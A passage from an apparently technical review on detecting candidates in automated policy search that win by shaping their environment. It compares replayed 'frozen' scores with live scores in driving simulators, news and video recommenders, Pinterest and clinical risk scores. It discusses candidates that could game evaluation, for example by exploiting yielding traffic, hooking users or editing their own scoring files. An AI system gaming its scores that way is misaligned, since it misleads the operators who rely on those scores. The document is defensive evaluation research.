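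The choice of reactive traffic also affects the gap. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) keep to the centre of their lane and respond only to the vehicle ahead, so at junctions they may drive into the test car's path. *nuPlan-R* gave learned behaviour to the cars most likely to interact with the test car and left the rest on replay. On a set of difficult scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 points out of 100 in IDM traffic to 67.33 in the new traffic, while the learned planner PlanTF rose from 60.34 to 73.41. Neither planner had changed, so their scores in fully replayed traffic would be the same as before. The new traffic therefore lowered PDM-Closed's gap by about 8 points and raised PlanTF's by about 13.

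Learned traffic is not a neutral standard either. Zhang and colleagues tested six learned simulators on their altered paths. With replayed traffic, 0.98 cars per scene hit the test car and were at fault. The best simulators cut this to 0.14. When SMART, one of the best, also controlled the test car, its rate was only 0.0125, because it could coordinate all the cars. The simulators that best resembled recorded driving did not always react best.

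*AutoWorld* (2026) reports larger failures in Nexus, the design that the *nuPlan-R* agents follow. When an outside planner controlled the test car, the car's collision rate with simulated traffic was 34.51% for a rule-based planner and 38.29% for a learned one. In the simulator that *AutoWorld* proposes, the rates were 10.48% and 13.05%. A live score in such traffic partly measures the simulator's errors, which could also explain any gap between frozen and live scores.

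For this reason, Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, train their driving model among reactive cars but test it on replay. They warn that a model trained on replay can learn to wait for a gap in traffic that the recording guarantees, instead of negotiating for one. That habit inflates the frozen score and could cancel out a gain from shaping in the live score. It is more cautious to report results for several kinds of traffic side by side, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with replayed cars, IDM cars and cars driven by SMART.

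### Has a planner won by never giving way?

If simulated drivers always brake to avoid a crash, a planner that never gives way could make the fastest progress, and a search that scored planners in such traffic would then favour it. No published experiment appears to have shown a planner gaining this way.

Some results hint that planners may gain from how other traffic behaves. The Simple planner ignores other traffic, yet it scores 0.05 higher when other cars react, presumably because some of them avoid it. It is still the worst of the four planners, and no search selected it. *Towards learning-based planning* warns that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage because the reactive cars follow a similar model. *nuPlan-R* suggests that rule-based planners "may take advantage" of simple traffic, since their scores fell when the traffic became more realistic. But that fall alone does not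 show how the planners earned their higher scores in simple traffic.

Other results count against the idea, at least for IDM traffic. *nuPlan-R* reports that IDM cars forced their way through junctions where a human would have yielded. When the test car repeated the human driver's recorded path on a random set of scenes, it scored 75.86 in IDM traffic and 94.25 in learned traffic, so IDM traffic penalizes even good driving. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner that learned by trial and error to maximize a reward, which might be expected to find such a trick. It scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. These scores are averages, so the planner could still have gained from pushing in on a few scenes.

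A direct test would place the winner of a search among cars that never yield. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a merging policy among vehicles that run the same policy, follow IDM, or hold a constant speed whatever happens. The policy merged without collisions or failures among the first two groups, but both can react, so this success does not show whether it relied on them to make room. A planner that depends on yielding should do much worse among constant-speed cars than a rival with the same score in reactive traffic. Counting how often other cars brake hard for each planner would help confirm the cause.

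### Taking and protecting the snapshot

The operator should take the snapshot before any candidate has acted, including in pilot runs, and record which policy was in charge at the time, because everyone else in the recording has already responded to that policy. For nuPlan, people drove the recording cars by hand, with instructions to drive naturally and safely, while most other driving datasets mix manual and automated driving. When a nuPlan recording is replayed, the cars that made room for the human driver will make room at the same moments for any planner.

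Such responses are harder to trace in a market. According to Byrd and colleagues, researchers studying real markets lack detailed data identifying individual traders. An outsider therefore cannot tell which recorded orders responded to the baseline's own trading.

Candidates must also be unable to write to the snapshot. If a candidate can edit the files that produce its frozen score, that score becomes a second live score. In *ABIDES*, trading programs have no direct access to each other, and all messages pass through a central program. In the 2024 NAVSIM competition, entrants submitted only planned paths, which the organisers scored on private data. Program search needs similar protection for its scoring code.

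The operator can check the protection by scoring the baseline again after every candidate. Some benchmarks, such as *NAVSIM*, give a deterministic planner the same score each time. If the baseline's frozen score changes on such a benchmark, something has altered the snapshot or the scorer. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, can then show which file changed.

Finally, the operator needs to decide how far a candidate may depart from the record before its frozen score becomes useless. The measure of departure depends on the setting. In a market, it might be the size of an order relative to the quantity on offer. In driving, it might be the distance between the planned and recorded paths. For a log of recommendations, it is how often the candidate chooses what the baseline chose. Importance weighting can partly correct for the mismatch between their choices.

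The operator can set the limit by running harmless variants of the baseline that depart from the record by increasing amounts, and counting the events that could not have happened, such as a recorded driver making no attempt to avoid a stationary car in plain view. The replay has reached its limit when these events start to change the scores. The operator should report the count with every frozen score and should not drop the affected scenes without disclosing it, because a candidate that works by provoking reactions may depart furthest from the record in those scenes.

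A shorter replay keeps candidates closer to the record. In the *NAVSIM* tests, agreement with the closed-loop score improved when the closed-loop run lasted 4 seconds instead of 15. But for a fair comparison, the live run has to cover the same period, so a short test cannot reveal shaping that builds up slowly.

### Contaminated snapshots

A snapshot is contaminated if it already contains the effects of earlier shaping, even if the candidate being scored didn't cause them. In an evolutionary search, a candidate resembles its parents, so it can benefit from habits that they gave to users.

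Suppose the video site takes its snapshot after half its users have picked up the habit from a month with a parent of the cliffhanger candidate. The candidate would earn 12.0 minutes from those users and 10.2 from the rest, so its frozen score is 11.1. If its live score is still 12.0, the gap is 0.9 minutes, half the gap with a clean snapshot. The baseline also benefits from the habit, scoring 10.75 on this snapshot instead of 10.0 on a clean one, so the candidate's frozen lead is 0.35 minutes instead of 0.2. The smaller gap and larger frozen lead make the candidate look less like a shaper and more like a genuine improvement.

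Contamination can also reach the live score through a learned simulator. Suppose an aggressive automated planner was driving when the training data were recorded, and other drivers had learned to keep clear of it. The simulated drivers may then keep clear too. A later version of that planner would benefit in both the replay and the reactive simulation, so the gap between its frozen and live scores would reveal little of that benefit.

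Operators can look for contamination by keeping every dated snapshot and scoring the original baseline on each one. On the video site, the baseline's rise from 10.0 to 10.75 would be a warning, but a holiday or a popular new series could have the same effect. The oldest snapshot is the least contaminated by the search but also the least like the present population. A site can partly avoid this tradeoff by setting aside a random group of users whom no candidate ever serves and taking each new snapshot from them. These users change over time along with everyone else, though they may still pick up habits from friends who use the site.

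## Estimating the frozen score from logged data

A news site cannot restore last month's readers and try a new recommender on them. It usually has only a log of what the baseline showed and how people responded. If the baseline showed a reader a story about football, the log doesn't record whether she would have clicked the story about taxes that a candidate would have shown her. Off-policy estimators are formulas that work around these missing outcomes. Some estimate the frozen score, but others also capture how the candidate would change people over time.

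### Replaying a random log

The replay method that Li and colleagues tested at Yahoo needs a log in which the baseline chose at random among K items, with the same probability for each. The replay then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty history and a total of zero.
2. Take the next visit from the log and give the candidate the recorded information about the user.
3. If the candidate picks the item that the user saw, add the recorded outcome to the total and the visit to the candidate's history.
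4. Otherwise, discard the visit and leave the history unchanged.
5. At the end of the log, divide the total by the number of visits kept.

The baseline's pick matches the candidate's with probability 1/K regardless of the user, so the kept visits are a random sample of all visits. If the visits are also independent draws from one fixed distribution, any history of T kept visits is as likely in the replay as in live service. Keeping T visits requires K × T logged visits on average.

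For a fixed policy, the error shrinks as the log grows, but for a candidate that learns as it runs, it may not. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that chooses between two items after seeing its first visitor and then keeps that choice. One item always gets a click and the other never does, so every run scores either 0 or 1, and it takes repeated runs to find the average of 0.5.

To compare replay with live results, Yahoo showed random articles to one group of visitors for ten days in November 2009. This produced a log of about 40 million events, with around 20 articles available at any moment. Another group saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate. Replaying the second group's policy on the random log gave click rates close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for the whole policy on each day.

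Visitors in the live group kept seeing the same winning article, and people probably click less on a story they have already passed over. Visitors in the random group mostly saw a different article each time. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of one article by one user as a single view. This removed the effect of repeated views from the comparison, but that effect is a small example of a reaction to the policy that replay misses. The close agreement is good evidence that replay measures how well a policy chooses articles, but little evidence that it works for policies that change their readers.

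Li and colleagues also tested three recommenders that learn. Yahoo's live system followed business rules that the log did not record, such as forcing an article onto the page for a set time, so the researchers compared ratios of replayed to live click rates. If replay affects two recommenders equally, their ratios should rise and fall together from day to day. The fitted slope was 1.019 between the simplest recommender and one that sorted users into 18 groups, and 1.113 between the simplest and a fully personalised one. Replay was therefore more reliable for comparing recommenders than for predicting their live click rates.

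### Weighting the log

Few sites can afford to show everything at random with equal probability. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) works with any baseline that makes random choices with known probabilities. For n logged visits, its estimate is

V_IPS = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / p(a|x)] × r,

where x is the recorded situation, a the action taken and r its outcome. The propensity p(a|x) is the probability with which the baseline took that action in that situation, and π(a|x) is the candidate's probability of taking it. An action that the candidate favours more than the baseline did gets a weight above 1.

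An invented news site shows each visitor either a plain or a sensational item. Calm users click plain items at a rate of 0.10 and sensational items at 0.12. Hooked users, who have acquired a taste for drama, click plain items at 0.10 and sensational items at 0.30. In the log, 20% of users are hooked. The candidate always shows sensational items.

Suppose the log has 10,000 visits and the baseline chose each item by tossing a fair coin. About 4,000 calm users saw a sensational item and clicked 480 times, and 1,000 hooked users saw one and clicked 300 times. Replay divides the 780 clicks by the 5,000 matching visits and gets 0.156. IPS weights each click by 1/0.5 = 2, divides the total by all 10,000 visits, and also gets 0.156.

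IPS works only if the propensities are right. Suppose the baseline had shown sensational items to 80% of hooked users and 20% of calm ones. With those propensities, IPS still gives 0.156. But if the site had recorded only the overall rate of 32% and used it for every visitor, IPS would give 0.21. This error would raise the frozen score and hide part of any gap between it and the live score.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) shows how easily such mixtures mislead, using data from the search engine Bing. The second advertisement on a page got clicks on 7.5% of pages when the first one's predicted click rate was high, and on 6.2% otherwise. But the difference reversed when the pages were split by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate. It became 4.8% against 5.1% where that rate was low, and 15.6% against 18.1% where it was high.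 This is probably because people looking for something to buy click more on every advertisement. Making choices at random and recording their probabilities protects against this kind of error.

IPS also needs overlap, meaning the baseline must have had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the news site's candidate shows quizzes and the baseline never did, no logged visit matches and the formula returns zero. Any live success would then look like a gap, even if the quizzes didn't change any visitors. This is a serious limitation for an automated search, whose purpose is to propose things nobody has tried. Weak overlap also makes the estimate unreliable. If the baseline showed quizzes to one visitor in 100, each click on a quiz counts 100 times, so a few chance clicks can largely determine the score.

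The doubly robust estimator reduces this dependence on individual clicks by adding a model that predicts outcomes. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, write it, for a candidate that picks one action π(x) in each situation, as

V_DR = (1/n) × Σ { q(x, π(x)) + I[π(x) = a] × (r − q(x, a)) / p(a|x) }.

Here q is the predicted outcome, and I is 1 if the candidate's action matches the logged one and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts with q and corrects it using the logged outcome when the actions match.

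Suppose the model wrongly predicts a click rate of 0.10 for sensational items in the coin-toss log. The 5,000 matching visits then have 280 more clicks than predicted. Each extra click counts twice, which adds 0.056 and brings the estimate to the correct 0.156. If the site had also recorded the propensity as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.17, while IPS would give 0.195. The bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensity, so it is zero if either the model or the propensity is correct.

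Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine classification datasets in which they knew every outcome. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per example and repeated this 500 times. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. The prediction model alone had a much larger bias. But if an action never appears in the log, the doubly robust estimate for it is just the model's prediction, so the estimator still requires overlap.

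### The users stay as the log recorded them

Dudík and colleagues assume that each situation comes from a fixed distribution and that the policy then chooses an action. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) makes the same assumption. These single-step estimators reweight the logged actions but keep the logged mix of users and situations. On the invented site, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.156, and the 0.8 and 0.2 would be the same for any candidate.

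Suppose the candidate goes live and its sensational items gradually hook everyone. Its click rate tends to 0.30, while its frozen score stays at 0.156. The gap of 0.144 comes entirely from the change in users, so it corresponds to steering, not learning. Single-step estimators exclude this change by construction, so they can serve as the frozen score.

For other purposes, failing to capture changes in the environment is a drawback. Bottou and colleagues ask how a system would have performed "during the data collection period" under a different policy, and they warn that the answer may not hold later. Showing too many irrelevant advertisements can teach people to ignore them, and changes in placement affect what advertisers bid. The researchers analyze these slower effects separately, using data from a system in equilibrium to estimate how a small intervention would move that equilibrium.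 A company needs both analyses to forecast revenue, but keeping them separate makes it easier to detect shaping.

The estimate leaves out only effects that carry over from one logged step to another. If the action is the first item of a session and the outcome is the session's length, r already includes the item's effect on the user's mood. If the outcome is whether the user returns within a month, r includes a month of such effects. An operator who wants to freeze users therefore has to use short steps and immediate outcomes. Even then, the estimate includes any effects the baseline had already had on its users, as any contaminated snapshot would.

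### Longer estimators include shaping

Trajectory estimators score sequences of visits. A common version weights the outcome at visit t by the product of all the weights so far:

ρ_t = [π(a₁|x₁) / p(a₁|x₁)] × … × [π(a_t|x_t) / p(a_t|x_t)].

This favours sequences that the candidate could have produced. Users in those sequences have already seen what the candidate would have shown them, so their recorded clicks include its effects on them.

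To see what this does to the gap, suppose each sensational item hooks a calm user with probability 1/4, and each plain item releases a hooked one. Under the coin-tossing baseline, the hooked share then stays at 20%. Under the candidate, it rises with every visit. The trajectory estimator gives these click rates for successive visits:

| Visit | Logged sequences that match so far | Estimated click rate | Long-run live rate (0.30) minus estimate |
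|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.156 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.192 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.219 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.254 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.289 | 0.011 |

Each estimate is correct for its own visit, but only the estimate for visit 1 measures how the candidate performs with users as the baseline left them. An operator who used the estimate for visit 10 as the frozen score would see almost no gap between the frozen and live scores, even though nearly half of the candidate's long-run click rate comes from hooking its users.

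A trajectory estimator can include only the shaping that the log contains. If it took 50 sensational items to hook someone, an estimator using sequences of ten visits would miss the effect. It would also miss habits that spread between friends once the candidate serves everyone, because the logged users' friends mostly saw a mixture of items.

Matches also become rarer as sequences get longer. With two equally likely actions and ten steps, only one sequence in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches a fixed policy. A log of 100,000 sequences would have about 98 matches, which gives the tenth-visit estimate a standard error of about 0.05. The first-visit estimate would use about 50,000 matches and have a standard error below 0.002. With 20 equally likely articles, as at Yahoo, only one ten-step sequence in about ten trillion would match.

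*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) calls this exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon" and proposes omitting the weights of negligible states from the product. Other estimators stop multiplying at the visit whose outcome they score, as in the table, or use the long-run frequency of each state. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that neither change is guaranteed to reduce variance for finite sequences, and derived conditions under which each does.

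Estimators that use long-run frequencies replace the product with the ratio of a state's frequency under the candidate to its frequency under the baseline. According to *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019), their variance is much smaller than that of typical trajectory methods. But they would make a poor frozen score. On the invented site, all users are hooked under the candidate and 20% are hooked under the baseline, so hooked users would get an extra weight of five and calm users a weight of zero. The estimate would be 0.30, and the gap between the frozen and live scores would disappear.

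### Predicting the change from the log

Estimators that include shaping can warn of it before a candidate goes live. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, distinguish passive change, which has outside causes, from active change, which the policy causes. In their example, a robot earns 8 points a day by walking to its task or 10 by running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers what either gait earns the next day. A method that treats the wear as passive would recommend running every day, because running always earns more than walking on any given day.

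The OPEN method weights the logged data twice. The first weighting estimates what the candidate would have scored in each past period, which amounts to a series of frozen scores. Because the baseline's actions changed the environment between those periods, OPEN also weights each score by how likely the candidate would have been to take the previous period's actions. This second weighting estimates how the score would have changed if the candidate had been running instead of the baseline. OPEN then fits a trend and extends it into the future.

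In one simulation, the baseline mostly walked and the candidate mostly ran. OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once the candidate replaced the baseline. In other simulations, an estimator that ignored change became more biased as the environment changed faster. OPEN usually did better, though its estimates could still vary widely when change was fast.

Comparing OPEN's forecast with a single-step estimate could predict the gap early. However, OPEN assumes that the environment always changes the same way and that a candidate's past scores are enough to predict its next one. Those assumptions are harder to defend in a search that keeps proposing new kinds of candidates. None of the experiments used people.

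### Learning candidates and changing seasons

A candidate that learns while it runs can have a gap between its frozen and live scores without influencing anyone. Replay keeps only one visit in K, so the candidate learns from less data than it would live. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (Nicol, Mary and Preux, 2014) compares this to time running K times faster. With K = 20 stories to choose from, a story that stays up for two days gives the replayed candidate as many visits as 2.4 hours of live service. A longer log does not help, because the extra visits concern other stories.

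This time-acceleration bias can lower a learner's frozen score, which creates a positive gap like the one shaping creates. It also favours candidates that learn quickly over those that eventually learn more. Nicol and colleagues suspect this is why a simple algorithm that ignored all information about users won a contest scored by replay on Yahoo data.

One remedy is to draw K × T visits at random from a log of T visits, allowing repeats, and replay the enlarged log. The learner then gets about T visits, as it would when running live. Adding a little random noise to the user information discourages the learner from memorising repeated visits. For policies that change with their history, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) combines the doubly robust estimator with a form of replay that uses more of the log but introduces a small, controllable bias.

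An operator can also freeze the candidate itself by scoring only the rule it has learned so far, but the live candidate must then stop learning too. Otherwise the frozen score and the live score measure different rules. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) give this mismatch as one reason offline estimates may not match online rewards. They use the estimates to screen candidates and do not expect them to predict the exact live ranking. Their online simulator uses the same fixed reward probabilities that generated the log, so candidates cannot change it. Running a learner in such a simulator would show how large a gap learning and chance can produce by themselves.

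Frozen and live scores can also differ because they cover different dates. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, point out that IPS and the doubly robust estimator estimate how a policy would have performed when the log was collected. Their alternative, OPFV, uses recurring time features, such as the day of the week. It estimates a score for a future Saturday by giving extra weight to logged Saturdays and ignoring the outcomes from other days, and it uses a prediction model to adjust for the remaining differences between dates.

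The researchers used this idea to train recommenders on a month of data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou and scored them on the following month. The score was the time people spent watching a video divided by its length. OPFV averaged 1.67 over ten runs, against 1.48 for the best earlier method. Results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31, and the researchers had to estimate these scores from logs too.

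In OPFV, users and their responses depend on the date but not on the candidate, so OPFV can estimate the frozen score for the dates of the live test without including the candidate's influence. It cannot account for an event with no precedent in the log unless the prediction model happens to capture it.

### Replay at Pinterest

*Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison from Pinterest, a site where people save pictures and links. The researchers wanted to decide when the site should fetch shopping items to show beside a picture that a user opens. For a small share of traffic, the site decided at random for each request, with equal probability of fetching or not. The replay kept only the requests for which a proposed policy agreed with the random decision.

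The main policies fetched shopping items if the predicted chance of a valuable shopping session exceeded a threshold. The researchers ran six thresholds live and compared the changes with the replay's predictions:

| Metric | Agreement between replay and live test |
|---|---|
| How often the site fetched shopping items | Within 1.1 percentage points at all six thresholds |
| Impressions (items displayed) | Within 1.2 percentage points at all six thresholds |
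| Clicks | Reliable direction, but more variance |
| Measures of whole sessions | A trend only, not an exact prediction |

At the strictest threshold, for example, replay predicted that fetching would fall by 78.5%, and it actually fell by 77.4%. Agreement depended on the type of policy as well as the metric. It was usually poor for policies that used the predicted difference between fetching and not fetching. Hou and colleagues attribute this to noise, since such a prediction combines the errors of two estimates.

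Replay was most accurate for the quantities that the policy controls most directly, such as how often the site fetches shopping items. These are the least informative about shaping, because a site can count them without knowing how people respond. If a policy changed its users, the effect would appear in clicks and sessions, where replay was less accurate, so a small gap between frozen and live scores on those metrics at Pinterest could be a replay error.

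The randomisation also limits what we can learn from the log. Pinterest randomised individual requests, so even the users in the random traffic saw a mixture of pages with and without extra shopping items. The log has few, if any, examples of someone who saw hardly any of these items for months. Hou and colleagues leave such feedback loops to future work, but they noticed that the live rate of fetching fell slowly from month to month, with no significant change in engagement. The decline might come from users, the season or updates to the models, and replaying separate requests cannot distinguish between these causes.

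## Measuring the live score

The A/B tests that large websites routinely run may not measure the live score well. An ordinary test gives the candidate a small share of the traffic for a few weeks and compares it with a control group on the same site. A candidate that wins by changing its environment may have too little traffic or time to change it, and the control group may benefit from any change the candidate does cause.

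### What a partial rollout measures

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, give a formula for the resulting error. Suppose the candidate θ serves a share ρ of the traffic, the baseline φ serves the rest, and D_ρ is the environment that this mixture produces. Writing S(θ, D) for the score of θ in environment D, as before, the A/B test measures

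S(θ, D_ρ) − S(φ, D_ρ).

The operator wants to know the live lead, which is how much the score would change if the candidate replaced the baseline everywhere:

S(θ, D(θ)) − S(φ, D(φ)).

Subtracting the live lead from the test result and regrouping the terms gives the bias:

Bias(ρ) = [S(θ, D_ρ) − S(θ, D(θ))] − [S(φ, D_ρ) − S(φ, D(φ))]

The first bracket is the error from scoring the candidate in a mixed environment instead of the one it would create by itself. The second is the same error for the baseline. When ρ is small, the mixed environment is almost the baseline's own, so the second bracket is close to zero and the first is close to S(θ, D(φ)) − S(θ, D(θ)), the candidate's frozen score minus its live score. A very small test in a shared environment therefore measures roughly the frozen lead, and an operator who compared its result with a replay would see almost no gap, however much the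 candidate would change its environment after launch.

Suppose the cliffhanger recommender on the invented video site changes what creators make instead of changing viewers' habits. It promotes serials, so creators make more of them, and every visitor chooses from the same catalogue. After a full launch, the candidate would score 12.0 minutes per visit instead of 10.2, and the baseline would score 11.5 on the new catalogue instead of 10.0. If the catalogue changes in proportion to the candidate's traffic, a 1% trial raises the candidate's score by only 0.018 minutes instead of 1.8. It also raises the control group's score by 0.015 minutes, so the difference between the groups grows by only 0.003 minutes.

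| Candidate's share of traffic | Candidate's group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.218 | 10.015 | 0.203 |
| 50% | 11.100 | 10.750 | 0.350 |
| 99% | 11.982 | 11.485 | 0.497 |

The live lead is 2.0 minutes, and no split of the traffic produces a difference close to that. If the baseline benefited from the new catalogue as much as the candidate did, the groups would differ by 0.2 minutes however the traffic was split, and the comparison would show no effect from the shaping.

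If the candidate instead worked by changing viewers' habits, and viewers did not pass those habits on to each other, a 1% test could measure the full 2.0 minutes, apart from random error. The test would have to keep each viewer in the same group until the habits had settled. Before choosing a design, the operator needs to consider whether a change would affect only the users who receive it or also something both groups share.

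Zheng and Zhao mainly worry that this bias leads sites to reject good candidates. A niche item may need a large audience before it becomes popular, and a multiplayer game may need enough players online at once. Creators have little reason to adapt to a recommender that serves few people, and the candidate usually trains on data that the baseline shaped. These effects lower a good candidate's test score, but they also hide shaping. The bias is reversed if a candidate would tire its audience after launch, in which case its gap is negative and a small test overrates it.

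The paper's evidence is thin. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, describe two cases. In the first, a new thumbnail format for recommended content reached different groups of users in two phases. A/B tests before each launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards consistently found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, or that items favoured by the new format gained exposure and then more engagement. In the second case, changes to the ranking objective produced small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards. The paper gives no effect sizes, sample sizes or error margins, and it does not explain how the later analyses separated the effect of the launch from seasonal effects or other changes. The cases fit the formula, but they do not show how large the bias usually is.

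### Letting the environment react

The cleanest design runs each policy in its own copy of the environment, where it receives all the traffic. This is easy in a simulator, as long as the simulator models the relevant reactions. A website cannot copy its users, but it can separate some of its own systems. Zheng and Zhao suggest training each model only on data from its own test group and giving both groups equal traffic. They warn that this can be prohibitively expensive at scale. On the video site, this method would also miss the shaping, because both groups would still choose from the same catalogue.

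A site can approximate separate copies by assigning each candidate whole countries, or clusters of people who mostly deal with one another. The candidate serves everyone in its cluster, so creators and friends there respond to it as they would after a launch. The results are less precise, however, because everyone in a country shares the same holidays, news and local catalogue. A test in 20 countries may be little more informative than 20 observations, even if it covers millions of people. The design fails when the changes a candidate causes spread across borders, for instance because creators sell the same serials everywhere.

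Staged increases in traffic don't require such borders. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage with a 50/50 split and checking whether the measured effect grows with exposure. On the video site, the difference between the groups would grow only from 0.23 minutes at 10% of traffic to 0.35 at 50%. The groups' separate scores are more useful, with the candidate's rising from 10.38 to 11.10 and the control's from 10.15 to 10.75. A straight line through the candidate's scores reaches 12.0 at full traffic, and one through the control's scores reaches 10.0 at zero traffic. The difference between these two values is the correct live lead of 2.0.

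This extrapolation assumes that the environment responds in proportion to traffic and has time to settle at each stage. A multiplayer game that becomes engaging only above some number of players would break the first assumption. Seasonal changes can also raise both groups' scores between stages, just as shaping does. Zheng and Zhao also suggest comparing how often the site shows each item before and after an increase in traffic. A growing share of serials would suggest that the catalogue had changed, while a uniform rise in viewing would suggest a seasonal effect.

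With alternating periods, the whole site switches between the baseline and the candidate, say every week in random order. This captures how shared things such as prices or queues react to each policy, as long as they react and recover within the week. The drawbacks are that every user is exposed to the candidate and that a year yields only 52 weekly observations. The design fails if effects carry over from one period to the next. For example, if the catalogue changes so slowly that it stays halfway between its two states all year, the candidate scores 11.10 in its weeks and the baseline 10.75 in the others, which is the same misleading difference of 0.35 as in a 50/50 split. Dropping the first days of each period helps only if the environment recovers within those days.

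A holdout instead runs the candidate on nearly all viewers and keeps a small random group on the baseline. The candidate's measured score is then close to its true live score, because the candidate largely determines the environment it runs in. The holdout group scores 10.0 if the candidate changed viewers' habits, because holdout viewers keep their old ones, but about 11.5 if it changed the catalogue, which they share. A holdout therefore protects the comparison only from changes that don't reach the holdout group.

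Holdouts can run for a long time and cover many launches. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps a group of users out of all its experiments to measure the experiments' cumulative effect. For an automated search, such a group would reveal the slow drift that a regularly updated baseline hides. But the site has to keep the old system running, and the holdout users miss every real improvement.

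### Holding patients out of a risk score

Medical researchers have studied holdouts most carefully, because a medical prediction often leads to treatment that makes it false. QRISK3, a score used to predict heart and circulatory disease, can prompt a doctor to prescribe drugs that lower blood pressure. If the drugs work, patients with high scores have fewer heart attacks than predicted. A new score fitted to their records would then underestimate the danger of high blood pressure. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) note in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that stronger treatment makes this bias worse.

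The bias affects evaluation as well as training. Take 1,000 patients who each have a 50% risk of an illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors who see the correct score of 50% treat them all, and about 100 fall ill. The correct score has a squared-error loss of 0.25 on these records, while a candidate score that gives everyone 10% has a loss of 0.09, so a search would promote the candidate. If doctors then trusted the 10% score and stopped the treatment, about 500 patients would fall ill.

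Repeated retraining does not necessarily correct the mistake. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the same two risks to describe a score that settles at 30%. Doctors respond to this moderate figure with a milder intervention, which leaves the real risk at 30%. The score matches its live data perfectly, but it doesn't show the 50% risk that the doctor needs to know when deciding on treatment.

The hospital can restore the missing comparison with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom it calculates no score. Their doctors treat them as they would have done before the score existed. When the hospital updates the score, it trains and tests the new version on these patients only. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because their low scores may be the reason they went untreated, and their doctors had still seen the scores.

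The paper's main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The ASPRE score estimates a woman's risk from an early examination and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe aspirin, which lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own. Women in the holdout would get no ASPRE score at their first scan and receive the best care available without it.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) that a random holdout can also measure how the score affects patients, since the two groups differ only in whether doctors see it. But if the same doctors treat both groups, they may learn from the scores which symptoms to worry about and apply this to holdout patients too, so the groups would no longer be properly separated.

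The size of the holdout is a compromise. Every patient in it loses the benefit of the score, but a small holdout produces an inaccurate update for everyone else. Suppose there are N patients and n of them are in the holdout. Each holdout patient suffers k extra illnesses on average, and each of the others suffers a/n, because the score becomes more accurate as n grows. The total is

k × n + (N − n) × a/n,

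which is lowest at n = √(aN/k). With invented values of N = 100,000, k = 0.01 and a = 0.4, the best holdout has 2,000 patients:

| Holdout size | Extra illnesses in the holdout | Extra illnesses among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 79.6 | 84.6 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 19.6 | 39.6 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 4.6 | 84.6 |

This covers a single update, while Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the harder case in which the true risks drift, so the hospital has to update the score repeatedly. They prove that, under their assumptions, a holdout strategy can keep the total cost growing no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the population is 1,000 times larger, the total cost is then about 100 times larger, so the cost per patient falls. The cost of any strategy that leaves a lasting error in the score grows in proportion to N, so the holdout strategy has a lower total cost in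 a large enough population.

Nobody knows k and a in advance, so the paper offers two ways to estimate the holdout size that minimizes harm to patients. One assumes a formula for how errors shrink with more data, and the other uses Bayesian emulation, which assumes less about how harm varies with holdout size. A holdout for detecting environment shaping must also be large enough to distinguish a gap from chance, which requires a separate sample-size calculation.

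One ethical objection to a holdout is that doctors owe each patient the best available care, and a holdout withholds useful information from some patients, who may not have consented if they were selected at random. Chislett and colleagues reply that doing without a holdout also harms patients. If every doctor uses the score for every patient, the next version becomes less accurate for the whole population, and people at high risk may miss treatment they need. A holdout limits the loss to a known group, whose members can still have any treatment available to other patients.

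This is a strong argument for a regulator, who has to consider all patients, but it does not fully answer the patient who develops pre-eclampsia because nobody calculated her score. Chislett and colleagues concede that random selection may breach the duty to the individual patient. Asking for volunteers respects people's choices, but volunteers are rarely typical, so the updated score may work badly for groups that don't volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals or regions treats neighbours equally but makes access to the score depend on where patients live. A holdout may be unjustifiable, even with consent, where going without the score could cause serious harm.

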